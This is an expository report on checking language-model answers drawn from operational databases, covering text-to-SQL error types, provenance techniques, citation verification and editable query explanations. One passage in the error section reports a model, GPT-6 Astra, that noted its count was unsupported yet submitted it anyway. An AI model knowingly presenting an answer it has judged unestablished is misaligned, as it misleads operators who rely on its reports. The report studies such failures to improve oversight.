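# Interfaces for checking and correcting language-model answers drawn from operational databases

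## How database answers are made and how they go wrong

An operational database holds the live records that an organisation runs on, such as a hospital's patient charts, a plant's work orders or a warehouse's stock list. Most are relational and keep records in tables, with a row for each thing or event and a column for each property, such as the date, the site or the pump number. Analysts and programs read the tables through SQL, the standard language of relational databases. An SQL query specifies the tables to read, the rows to keep and the sum or count to return.

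The people who know the work best have seldom learned SQL. A nurse, production planner or maintenance engineer who wanted a figure used to look it up in a fixed report, or ask an analyst and wait. Now such a person, whom this report calls the operator, can type a question in ordinary language, and a language model finds the relevant tables, writes the query, runs it and turns the result into a sentence. Researchers call the query-writing step text-to-SQL.

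The answer comes back quickly and reads well whether or not it is right. An operator who cannot read SQL can check it only against what they already know about the ward or the plant. Designers disagree about what else an interface should show them.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a maintenance planner asks how many pumps at the North site had a seal failure in the third quarter. The system starts with the tables' names, their columns and any notes the data's owners have attached. In a large organisation, it must search for the right tables. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a platform of 70,000 datasets, where one employee complained of spending "tons of time" on telling similar tables apart. So, besides column names, their agent retrieves past queries, expert descriptions, the program code that fills each table, company documents and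 corrections saved by earlier users. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) calls matching a question's words to tables and columns "schema linking". It also lists components that some systems add to write parts of a query, correct it and rank candidate queries.

For the planner's question the model settles on a table of work orders and writes this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM work_orders
WHERE site = 'North'
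  AND failure = 'seal'
  AND reported BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

The database runs the query and returns 3. The model then writes that three pumps at the North site had a seal failure in the third quarter. The table holds seven work orders for those months:

| Work order | Pump | Site | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | P-11 | North | seal |
| W2 | P-11 | North | seal |
| W3 | P-14 | North | seal |
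| W4 | P-20 | North | bearing |
| W5 | P-22 | (blank) | seal |
| W6 | P-30 | South | seal |
| W7 | P-25 | (blank) | seal |

The plant's asset register, a separate list of its equipment and where each item is, also lists P-22 and P-25 at North. So the right answer is 4: P-11, P-14, P-22 and P-25.

The query counted work orders instead of pumps, so it counted P-11 twice. It also took the site from a column that was blank on W5 and W7, so it left out those two orders. The first error raised the count and the second lowered it, giving 3. Correcting both gives the right answer, 4, while correcting only the site, by taking it from the register, gives 5. A planner who notices the double entry for P-11 and sensibly removes it gets 2, which is further from the right answer than the original 3.

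Many questions don't need SQL. When the answer is in a nurse's note or a discharge letter, the system retrieves passages of text or loads the patient's whole record, and the model writes its answer from that text. A source record is a stored row or passage from which the system computed or wrote its answer. Provenance is the account of which source records and operations produced that answer.

### Two systems in use

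*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a text-reading system built by Stanford Medicine. A clinician opens a tab inside the electronic health record and chooses which kinds of data to include and from what period. The system assembles the patient's record and loads it into the model's context, the text available to the model when it composes an answer. If the record is too long, the system splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and ran more than 23,000 sessions. Summaries made up 30% of the queries, and another 28% were look-ups in the record, such as whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy.

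By July 2026, use had grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Only 40% of usage now goes through the chat window. The rest goes through programmatic connections that automate routine work, such as screening 600 charts for the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care.

OpenAI applied the same idea to business data on 10 September 2026, when it launched a Data agent inside ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. According to the launch announcement, *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent connects to common data platforms such as Snowflake, Google BigQuery and Amazon Redshift, uses a company's own metric definitions to interpret questions, and builds dashboards that staff can share. Nearly all of OpenAI's product team and more than two thirds of its sales and marketing organisation use such agents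 to analyse company data. The product grew out of the internal tool that Xu and colleagues described. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reported that OpenAI compares the agent's results with those of its own data tools but has not released an accuracy figure.

### How often the answers are right

Accuracy figures have to come from public tests. Most of these measure execution accuracy, which means the grader runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. Comparing query text would be far too strict, because many different queries return the same result. In an early pilot for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Oracle databases, an old, small model (GPT-4o-mini) matched the reference text on 2 of 46 questions but the reference result on 28 of 45.

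The leading systems now do very well on the best-known tests. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* draws on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. When it appeared in 2024, GPT-4o answered 10.1% of its questions correctly, compared with 86.6% on its predecessor, Spider. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) report in *Argo-Bench* that the top score on Spider 2.0's main version, a set of 547 questions, had risen from 23.8% to 96.7% on the leaderboard by 24 September 2026. On BIRD, an older test, the top score that day was 82.4%, compared with a human baseline of 93.0% set by data engineers and database students. However, auditors have found that many of the reference answers in both Spider 2.0 and BIRD are wrong.

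Models score lower when the tables alone don't explain what the data means. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) simulated companies that keep outdated copies beside their operational tables and record their business rules only in memos and glossaries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, answered 41.9% of the questions correctly from table descriptions alone, 56.2% when given one retrieved document, and 76.6% when given tools for searching documents and tables. *Era by Eon* (2026) reports that, in another simulated company, Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered 25 of 27 questions whose answers a program could compute from the records. When the necessary knowledge was hidden elsewhere in the company, the same model in the same agent program was right in 15 of 24 runs, and in 18 of 24 with a different agent program.

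The lowest headline figure comes from *Argo-Bench*, whose authors work at TextQL, a vendor of data agents. *Argo-Bench* simulates a food delivery company with 235 database tables and sets 210 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models available in September 2026, solved 34.8% of them. That figure is a poor guide to the chance of a correct answer to a question like the planner's, because many of the tasks call for forecasts or for decisions such as which accounts to ban. On the finance tasks, the same model averaged 90 points out of 100.

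Not every organisation runs a leading model. An Oracle engineer spent four months adapting a small model, with 8 billion parameters, for an internal customer who required it to run without graphics processors. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 79.9% on the original Spider and 25.3% on BIRD. On 100 questions from the customer's real workload, 6 of its queries would not compile. A database reports such failures by itself, but it does not report whether the other 94 queries answered the right question, and the acceptance targets did not include this either.

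Counting unsupported claims is the natural way to measure errors in text answers. Shah and colleagues used software to check the statements in 719 ChatEHR summaries against the patient records. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Half of the summaries had at most one such claim, so most of the errors were in the other half.

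### The kinds of error

*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of an agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, by the stage at which they arise. The agent answered 50 business questions three times under each of two model configurations, and the team recorded every table it read and every query it ran. Most of these types of failure occur in any system that answers from a database.

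The model may read the wrong table, because large databases contain many near-duplicates. In the largest company that Zhang and colleagues simulated, a coffee chain with 1,000 operational tables, the authoritative table had redundant copies in 68% of the tasks. A wrong table can still give a nearly correct number. When an agent at Thumbtack was asked to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before, it chose a plausible revenue table and came within about 0.3% of the reference figures, but the finance team prescribes a different table. Half of the stronger configuration's 30 finance runs had this fault. A related error is the wrong join, where the query links the rows of two tables incorrectly. For example, if the planner's query linked each work order to a list of technicians' visits, an order with three visits would appear three times.

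A wrong filter keeps or drops the wrong rows, and blank values are a well-known cause. In SQL, a comparison with a blank value is neither true nor false, so the query drops the row. Filtering for sites equal to North therefore drops W5 and W7, whose sites are blank, and so would filtering for sites other than South. A simulated bank in *SynthCorp* has the same problem. Its codebook defines net deposit inflow as credits minus debits, excluding loans and interest, which carry special codes. Ordinary transfers have no code, so a filter that excludes the loan and interest codes also drops the ordinary transfers.

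A query can also mistake what one row represents, which analysts call the grain. The planner wanted to count pumps, but the table has one row per work order. The simulated bank keeps month-end copies of the accounts alongside the current table, and a query that adds up balances across the copies counts the same money up to twelve times.

A wrong definition is harder to see, because the table, filter and unit can all be correct. A count of failures, for example, depends on whether a seal replaced at a routine inspection counts as one. One task in *Argo-Bench* is to determine whether discount offers paid off among members and non-members of a delivery service. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days and then lose them, but their contract stays open for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs wrongly used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of these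 got every other figure right to within a few dollars.

A correct query can return a wrong answer when the data are wrong or incomplete. A technician may enter a September repair in October, or never. When an OpenAI employee asked why use of one product feature had dipped in December 2025, the cause was a logging fault that had undercounted use since 13 November. The agent found the fault because it could search company documents as well as tables, but a query over the faulty table would not have revealed it. In another *Argo-Bench* task, the company's app sends location reports every half hour, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every monthly count wrong. GPT-6 Astra described the gap in its working notes and wrote that the count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but it still submitted the count.

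Finally, the written answer can differ from the query result. In runs of the stronger Thumbtack configuration, 7.3% of final answers directly contradicted what the query had returned. The planner's answer contains a milder error of this kind, because the query counted three work orders but the answer reports three pumps. In ChatEHR, where the whole task is writing from the record, a manual review during the pilot found mostly mistakes in the order of events, confused lab values and vital signs, actions attributed to the wrong person, and misread care plans, such as a lung work-up presented as a cardiac one.

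### Why most errors are silent

A silent error is a query that runs and returns a plausible result but answers a different question from the one the operator asked. *ESQ-Bench* calls this "silent semantic divergence" in its title. Silent errors occur because the database does not compare the query with the operator's question. It rejects a query that names a column it does not have, but runs any well-formed query over columns that exist.

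Automatic repair leaves errors that are even harder to notice. When an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance because a bad join has returned no rows, OpenAI's agent investigates and tries again. This is useful, but it means that the error messages and empty tables a layperson could have recognised as failures mostly disappear before anyone sees them. A count of 3 where the correct answer is 4 doesn't look wrong, so it doesn't trigger a retry. Xu and colleagues name bad joins, misplaced filters and unhandled blanks as faults that "silently invalidate results", and unhandled blanks are one of the two faults in the pump query. The dashboard tasks in *Argo-Bench* suggest that such errors are common, since 66.9% of the tables that passed the structural checks scored zero on their values.

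An answer can go wrong because the question is flawed. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 sound questions and planted one flaw in each, such as an ambiguous term, a contradiction or a reference to data that the database lacks. They gave both versions to 16 models with ordinary instructions to write SQL. On average the models recognised 32% of the flaws, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49%. When a model doesn't recognise a flaw, it typically makes an assumption and answers anyway. Asked about "person with id 5" in a database with no table of persons, it may assume, without saying so, that the person is an actor. Some assumptions are reasonable, and some systems disclose them. If a question gives no dates, OpenAI's internal agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions next to the answer, but the operator still has to read the list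 and notice which ones matter.

Asking the same question several times would expose many silent errors, but operators ask only once. With the stronger configuration at Thumbtack, the choice of tables or the interpretation of the question changed between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, although each answer was coherent on its own.

### Reliance and how to measure it

If the system does not flag its own errors, much depends on whether the operator catches them. Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so distrusting every answer is also inappropriate. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the human tendency to substitute a machine's output for one's own search and judgement, even when contrary evidence is available. Shah and colleagues list automation bias among the risks of saving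 time with AI, and Stanford's training video tells clinicians to verify an output before they base a decision on it.

Overall accuracy is a poor gauge of any of this. Give people a system that is right 95% of the time, and those who accept everything will score 95% without having checked a single answer. Experimenters therefore often have participants answer alone first, then show them the system's advice, then let them answer again. Two groups of cases are informative, and each yields a rate:

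- Among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, the share in which the person adopted the advice. Researchers call this relative AI reliance.
- Among the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept to the right answer. The usual name is relative self-reliance.

Suppose participants start with a wrong answer and receive correct advice in 40 cases, and switch to the advice in 30 of them (75%). In another 20 cases they start with the right answer and receive wrong advice, and they keep their answer in 5 (25%). Someone who always accepts the advice would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it would score 0% and 100%. An interface helps when it raises one rate without lowering the other. If the first rate rises and the second falls, the interface may only have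 made people more trusting.

Both rates apply only when the person had an answer before the system gave one. They cover, for example, a planner who remembers four pumps in the workshop over the summer and then reads that there were three. A planner who asks because they have no idea falls outside both rates, and can tell that the 3 is wrong only if something on the screen reveals it.

### Four views on the remedy

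There are four competing views of what that something should be. The first is to show the source records, so that the planner can open the rows behind the number and find P-11 listed twice. The second is to show the query as a series of plain steps, such as "keep the work orders whose site is North", which the operator can inspect and edit. The third is to indicate doubt, either by displaying a signal such as agreement, the share of repeated runs whose result matches the answer shown, or by abstention, which means withholding an answer the system rates as too weak to show. The fourth is to move most of the checking from the operator to a verifier and approved definitions. A verifier is a program, often a second model, that checks whether the query fits the question. Approved definitions are set in advance by the people who own the data, and specify what counts as a seal failure and which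 table to use for a pump's location.

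## Showing the source records

Showing source records lets operators check an answer against what they already know. A maintenance planner may be unable to read a query, but has handled work orders for years, remembers some of the repairs and knows which technician files a follow-up visit as a new failure. If the interface shows the three work orders behind an answer of "3", the planner can use that knowledge to check the count, which is hard to do from the number alone. The records are also independent evidence, because the plant's staff wrote them before anyone asked the question. A model's explanation of its answer may repeat the misunderstanding that made the answer wrong.

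Deutch, Frost and Gilad (2020) argue in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* for showing source records to people who query databases in plain language. Their example is a request for the organisations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005. If the system misunderstands "database conferences", it still returns a plausible list of organisations. Their program therefore accompanies each organisation with a sentence naming an author who works there, a paper, the conference and the year. If the sentence names a medical conference, the reader knows that the system misread the question.

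### Why, where and how

To show the source records beside an answer, the system has to identify them. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the location from which the query copied a value. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which records how the query combined the source rows.

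The corrected pump query shows all three. It takes each pump's site from the asset register instead of the work order:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT w.pump
FROM work_orders w JOIN assets a ON a.pump = w.pump
WHERE a.site = 'North'
  AND w.failure = 'seal'
  AND w.reported BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

Let w1 to w7 stand for the seven work orders, and a11 for P-11's row in the register, a14 for P-14's, and so on. The query returns four pumps:

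| Result | Why (sufficient sets of rows) | Where (cell copied) | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-11 | {a11, w1}, {a11, w2} | pump column of W1 and W2 | a11·w1 + a11·w2 |
| P-14 | {a14, w3} | pump column of W3 | a14·w3 |
| P-22 | {a22, w5} | pump column of W5 | a22·w5 |
| P-25 | {a25, w7} | pump column of W7 | a25·w7 |

Each set in the second column is a witness. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as a subset of the records that is enough to guarantee the result. P-11 has two witnesses because either work order, together with the register row, would put it on the list. A flat list of the rows involved (a11, w1, w2) would not show that only one of the work orders is needed.

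Where-provenance depends on the wording of the query. If the first line selected `a.pump` instead of `w.pump`, the results would be identical, but the query would copy "P-11" from the register. Cheney and colleagues show the same effect with a database of travel agencies. So two equally correct queries can send the planner to different records, and here only the work order mentions a seal.

To compute the last column, the system multiplies the labels of rows that a result needs together, as in a join, and adds labels when a result can arise in alternative ways. A filter multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. Green and colleagues proved that the usual laws of database queries hold for such labels exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring, a structure in which addition and multiplication behave as in school algebra but subtraction isn't required.

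The planner can then test changes to the source records without running the query again. The expression for P-11 is a11·w1 + a11·w2, or a11·(w1 + w2). Setting every label to 1 gives 2, the number of ways P-11 qualifies. If W2 turns out to be a mistaken entry, setting w2 to 0 leaves 1, so P-11 stays on the list. If the register is wrong and P-11 is actually at South, setting a11 to 0 removes it. The labels can also be replaced with security levels. Multiplication then takes the stricter of two levels and addition the more lenient, and the result is the clearance a person needs to see that P-11 is on the list.

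A list of contributing rows can't show, in general, whether a result still holds when one of those rows is unreliable. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results both draw on rows r and s, but one has the expression 2s² + rs and the other 2r² + rs. The first result can be derived in three ways, two of which use only s, so it still holds if r turns out to be unreliable. The second does not, because every way of deriving it uses r.

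A system can attach the labels to the tables as an extra column and rewrite the query so that it combines labels as it combines rows. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes a version that is not tied to one database product. The technique works whether a model or an analyst wrote the SQL. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) uses why-provenance in explanations of model-written queries.

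### Counts and sums over many rows

The planner asked for a number, but the expressions above describe only the rows of a list. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) shows why labels on rows are not enough for totals. In its example, a department's three employees have salaries of 20, 10 and 15. The total is 45, but it falls to 30 without the third employee and to 35 without the second. A label on the total's row would need a separate entry for every possible set of deletions, and the number of sets doubles with each added employee.

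They label the values inside the total instead:

p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15

The sign ⊗ links each value to the row that supplied it. Setting p3 to 0 and the other variables to 1 gives 30. The expression has one term per employee, so it stays manageable as the table grows.

The faulty pump query and the corrected one have visibly different expressions:

- Faulty: w1⊗1 + w2⊗1 + w3⊗1 = 3
- Corrected: δ(a11·w1 + a11·w2)⊗1 + δ(a14·w3)⊗1 + δ(a22·w5)⊗1 + δ(a25·w7)⊗1 = 4

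The operation δ keeps zero as zero and changes any other value to 1, so P-11 counts once no matter how many work orders it has. *ProvSQL* (2025), a system that tracks provenance through SQL queries, uses δ and also supports aggregates.

No operator will read such an expression, which may have thousands of terms for a yearly total. The simplest alternative is to show a random sample of the rows, but a sample often misses rare faults. If 5% of the rows are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Double counting is even harder to catch because the reader has to see both rows. With 2,000 rows, a given pair appears together in about one of every 10,000 samples of 20.

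Grouping the records makes duplicates much easier to spot. If the interface lists pumps instead of work orders and sorts them by number of orders, P-11 comes first with a 2 beside it. For a sum, sorting by amount makes more sense, since one mistyped invoice can outweigh a thousand correct ones.

Deutch and colleagues automate the grouping by factoring out what the explanations share, just as a11·w1 + a11·w2 becomes a11·(w1 + w2). The factored explanation might read "P-11, which is at North, had seal failures on work orders W1 and W2". They allow only groupings that fit the grammar of the question, so the explanation follows the order of the user's question. Finding the shortest such grouping is computationally hard, so their program uses a greedy method to find a good one. It can also replace any group with a count, such as the number of papers per author or per organisation. These counts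 suit drill-down, in which the operator starts from the total, opens a group that looks too large or too small, and continues to a single record.

### What the operator sees on the screen

The basic interface pattern links each claim in the answer to its source. If the model writes the links itself, it can attach a claim to the wrong record. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, reduced this risk by having the model write the name of a data field wherever a value belongs. In a basketball report, for example, the model writes a placeholder for the visiting team's city, and a separate program replaces it with "Portland". Because the placeholder identifies the field, the program can highlight the word and display its source when the reader points at it. If the model adds two fields together, the sum keeps references to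 both.

A hand check of the references in 20 basketball summaries found that more than 99% pointed to the right field with either of two models. Searching the finished text for matching values was right for only 35% of references with one model and 46% with the other, since a number like 30 may occur in many fields. In a study with readers, the links cut average checking time by 20%.

Placeholders also prevent copying errors, such as those that made some Thumbtack answers contradict their query results, but they don't fix errors in the query. A placeholder for the pump count would still insert the wrong number, 3, with a link to the query's result. For the link to be useful to the planner, it has to continue from the result to the work orders, which requires the database provenance described above.

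Linked text and linked table rows need different displays. For a nurse's note or a discharge letter, the interface usually opens the document with the relevant passage highlighted. The surrounding lines should stay visible, because the previous sentence may show that the finding belongs to an earlier admission. For a table row, the interface can show the record on a card, in the format the operator knows from daily work. A card for W2 would include fields the query didn't use, such as the technician's remarks, and these may reveal that W2 was a second visit for the same leak. A button on the card can open the record in the plant's own system, where the planner can correct it.

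The card should also show when the system read the data, because operational records change. Suppose the system answers at eight in the morning and a technician reclassifies W3 from a seal failure to a bearing failure at noon. A planner who opens W3 in the afternoon will think the answer was wrong when the system gave it. Storing the row as it was at eight avoids this confusion. If the system queries a nightly copy, the card should give the time of the copy, since a query run a minute ago may return yesterday's records.

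### When a model read the records

Query rewriting doesn't work when a model answers from a patient's chart or a long report, because there is no query to rewrite. The model reads the whole text at once, so nobody can follow the computation row by row. The model's own citations of the sentences it used are unreliable. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested such citations in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, using five sets of 500 questions about papers, encyclopaedia articles, contracts and medical texts. They gave a model only the cited sentences and asked the same question again. GPT-4o's citations reproduced the original answer in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the set. Sentences chosen by a similarity search did no better, even when they made up a tenth of the document.

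Their program, BLIP, turns this test into a search method. It defines verifiable provenance as a selection of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. The selection is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP finds such a selection in two phases:

1. **Pruning.** It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It then gives the model the best block, the best two, and so on until the answer reappears. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search over the ranking.
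2. **Refinement.** It deletes sentences from the surviving blocks and asks the question again after each deletion. If the answer holds, the sentence stays out, and if it changes, the sentence goes back. To save time, BLIP can delete one sentence, then two, then four, and return to one after a failure. It repeats the whole pass until nothing more can go.

BLIP keeps a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so the final selection is guaranteed to reproduce the answer. It stops only when every remaining sentence is necessary. This guarantee holds for any model and needs no access to the model's internals, but it depends on correctly judging when two answers are equivalent. BLIP uses a model to decide this unless the answers come from a fixed list. In tests on labelled sentence pairs, models used this way were right about 94% of the time.

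The selections averaged between 3% and 11% of the text on the five sets. Finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question and took four to ten seconds. For two sets of questions about tables, the correct source rows were known in advance. BLIP's selection always contained them and matched them exactly for at least 96% of the questions, while GPT-4o's own citations matched exactly for 62% to 79%.

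BLIP guarantees that the passage leads the model to its answer, but not that the answer is right or that the passage would convince a person. Lin and colleagues give the example of a paper's publication year, which the model may reproduce correctly from a bibliography entry for a different paper. BLIP can therefore search for several separate selections of text and let the user judge them. Averages are also a problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone counts as minimal provenance, although it doesn't explain the answer.

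In the user study, eight people each judged answers about four documents (police reports, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report) with BLIP's passages, with passages from a similarity search, and with no passages. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search results 3.1. They said BLIP gave the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with about 21% for the search. Without any passages, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. One police passage mentioned an "involved officer" without making clear whether the officer had used force. Participants wanted highlighting inside long passages, and Lin and colleagues suggest controls to widen or narrow the selection. The study measured preference but not whether people with BLIP's passages rejected more wrong answers, and eight participants would have been too few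 to settle that.

### Rows wrongly left out

The main objection to this view is that the rows behind an answer can show only what the answer wrongly includes. If a bad join triples a work order, the planner sees it three times, and if the query also took South's pumps, the planner sees South on the cards. But the rows behind the answer of 3 don't include W5 or W7, which the query wrongly omitted. A careful planner who removes the duplicate P-11 therefore gets 2, which is further from the correct count, and is more confident in it.

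W5 fails the faulty query's site filter, so w5 is multiplied by 0 and drops out of the expression. An interface built on that expression can't display W5, however good its links, cards and highlighting are.

Even the example Deutch and colleagues use to motivate their explanations has this problem. Besides a misreading of "database conferences", they mention a system that applies "after 2005" to the year a conference began rather than the year a paper was published. A conference founded after 2005 can only have published papers after 2005, so every paper in the explanations would fit the question. A reader would have to notice that papers from older conferences, such as SIGMOD and VLDB, are missing.

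Reducing a text to a minimal passage makes the omission worse. Suppose a chart lists a penicillin allergy on page 2, a specialist rules it out on page 30, and the model overlooks page 30 and reports the allergy. Deleting the specialist's note doesn't change the model's answer, so BLIP deletes it. The clinician then sees a short, clear passage that supports the wrong answer, but not the specialist's note, which is in the roughly 90% or more of the text that BLIP removed.

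### Asking why something is missing

Database researchers use why-not provenance to explain why a result the user expected is absent. *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) is an early treatment. The method starts from the missing item. Suppose the planner remembers that P-22 was in the workshop in August and asks why it isn't in the answer. The system looks for source rows that could have produced P-22, finds W5 and follows it through the query. W5 meets the date and failure conditions but not the site condition, so the system reports that the site condition removed it.

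This is a query-based explanation, which *To not miss the forest for the trees* (Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes as identifying the operators in a query that are responsible for the missing answer. An instance-based explanation identifies the data responsible instead, in this case W5's missing site. The planner might want either, since the remedy could be to change the query or to fill in the site. An answer can also be missing for more than one reason. If the technician had also entered W5 as a "leak", relaxing the site condition alone would not restore P-22 to the answer.

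*Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) describes an interactive way to explain why an item is missing from the results in Datalog, a rule-based query language. The user names the missing item and chooses a rule that should have produced it, and the system marks which parts of the rule hold and which fail. For P-22, the display could be a checklist with three entries: reported in the third quarter, yes; seal failure, yes; site is North, no (blank). A planner could understand this checklist without knowing SQL, but choosing the rule would be harder.

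Vaguer questions have far more possible explanations, because a result can be absent in many more ways than it can be present. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)*, describe an Airbnb analyst who asks why a search for one date in a Seattle neighbourhood found no shared rooms. The query could have produced a shared room from any combination of listing, name, property type, neighbourhood and price. In a toy database of six listings, that makes 6 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 failed combinations, and in the full data about 15 trillion. A single combination is a poor answer, because it might explain only that listing 8403 was not available for $130 that day, without covering other prices or other listings.

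Their program draws a random sample of the failures and summarises them as patterns with some values left blank. One pattern is that no shared room in an apartment in that neighbourhood was available on that date at any price. The program lists each pattern with the share of failures it covers, which is about 12.8% for this one in the full data. The user sees a few patterns, chosen to cover many failures while staying specific enough to be informative.

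Unlike source records, why-not provenance requires the user to suspect that a result is missing and to describe it. The planner who remembers P-22 can do this, but a planner who asked because they had no idea how many pumps had failed cannot. A count makes a missing result harder to notice, because the answer 3 doesn't list the pumps. Herschel and Hernández's *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* extended the explanations to queries with grouping and aggregation, but the user still has to say which result they expected.

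An interface could run the question for the user. Lee and colleagues allow blanks in the question as well as in the explanation, so the system could routinely check which third-quarter seal failures are missing from the count. For the faulty query, it would find work orders W6, whose site is South, and W5 and W7, which have no site recorded. A line under the answer reading "2 seal failures left out because no site was recorded" would give the planner the clue missing from the source rows.

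The designer would have to decide which conditions to relax. Relaxing the site condition returns three work orders here, but in a company with 50 plants it would return every other plant's seal failures. The two blanks would then stand out only if the interface grouped the rows by reason. Relaxing the failure condition as well would add every bearing and motor repair. The method can find only rows in the tables it searches, so it would miss a September repair that the technician hasn't entered yet.

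## Showing the query in steps the operator can edit

The planner can see why W5 is missing from the answer by reading the query, which contains the condition that removed it. The records behind the answer don't show this. This is one reason to restate the query in plain language and let the operator change it. This approach assumes that most wrong answers come from misreading the question, so the operator should check how the question was read. The restatement also stays short however large the database is, since three sentences can describe a query over seven work orders or seven million. And when the operator corrects the query instead of the number, the new answer accounts for records they have never seen.

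### Restating the question

In 1974, E. F. Codd, the IBM researcher who devised the relational model, proposed a system for "casual users", who need data but will never learn a query language. It would discuss the question with the user, restate it in English and ask for confirmation. Codd called the design RENDEZVOUS, and his team reported on an experimental version in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978). As Templeton and Burger explained in *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* (1983), it sent nothing to the database until the user was satisfied with its interpretation. Users therefore judged the interpretation before a plausible result could mislead them into accepting a wrong one.

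In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), Shneiderman doubted that people would put up with this. He warned that the ambiguities of English would lead developers to build "long and tedious clarification dialogs", which even careful users would have to sit through. He also described silent errors. If a valid query returns something reasonable, he asked, "how are users to know that there is a bug?"

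NaLIR, a system from 2014, kept the dialogue short by resolving easy ambiguities automatically and asking the user only about hard ones. Li and Jagadish's *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* illustrates this with a request for authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000. VLDB is both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR picks the conference and offers the journal as an alternative. It then offers up to five readings of the whole sentence. Finally, it adds the conditions the question left implicit, so that Bob's papers, like each author's, are counted only if they appeared in VLDB after 2000. A user who meant everything Bob ever published can delete the added words. Li and Jagadish argue that people find it easier to recognise the right reading than to compose it.

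Fourteen people who knew little about query languages took part in a test of NaLIR. Each did seven tasks on a database of academic papers with the full system, seven with the explanations and choices switched off, and seven on the database's own website, where users narrowed results by clicking through categories. The experimenters described the tasks in Chinese and had participants write their questions in English, so that participants couldn't copy the wording of the descriptions.

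Participants completed 88 of 98 tasks with the full system and 56 of 98 on the website. The version without explanations is the more useful comparison, because it resembles a system that shows only an answer. It got 64 of 98 tasks right, and participants noticed only seven of its failures, five of them because the result was empty. Most of the errors they missed were in totals and counts, like the planner's. With explanations on, they accepted four wrong answers, all because the explanation was ambiguous. Everyone used the version without explanations first, the full system second and the website last, so practice may explain some of the full system's lead over the version without explanations, but not its lead over the website.

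### From a query to a list of steps

NaLIR showed users how it had interpreted the question. Later designs explain the query itself, which is closer to what the database does. *DIY* (Debug-It-Yourself; Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) links words in the question to parts of the query, so a planner could see that "North" became a condition on the site column. Users can choose other columns, values or operations from drop-down menus. DIY also explains the query and runs it on a small, relevant sample of the data, so that users can work out the answer by hand and compare. Its exploratory study observed how 12 people looked for errors but did not report how many tasks they completed. Some users were confused because the result on the sample can differ from the result on the full database.

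*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, which made the explanation editable. STEPS produces the text without a language model. A parser splits the query into clauses, such as the one that names the tables and the one that filters the rows, and fixed rules translate each piece. `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where", an equals sign becomes "is", and `COUNT(*)` becomes "the number of records". The program then puts the sentences in the order in which the database carries out the clauses. The database starts with the tables, so "Return" comes last, even though SQL puts what to return first. If one query contains another, the explanation describes each separately and refers to "the result of the first query".

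Translating queries into English is an old idea. *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language* (Lowden and De Roeck, 1986) did it to help users verify the queries a natural-language interface had written. *Logos* (Kokkalis, Vagenas and colleagues, 2012) represented the query as a graph, attached a text template to each link and followed the links to compose a description. The STEPS rules follow the grammar of SQL, so they can combine to describe nested queries for which nobody has written a template.

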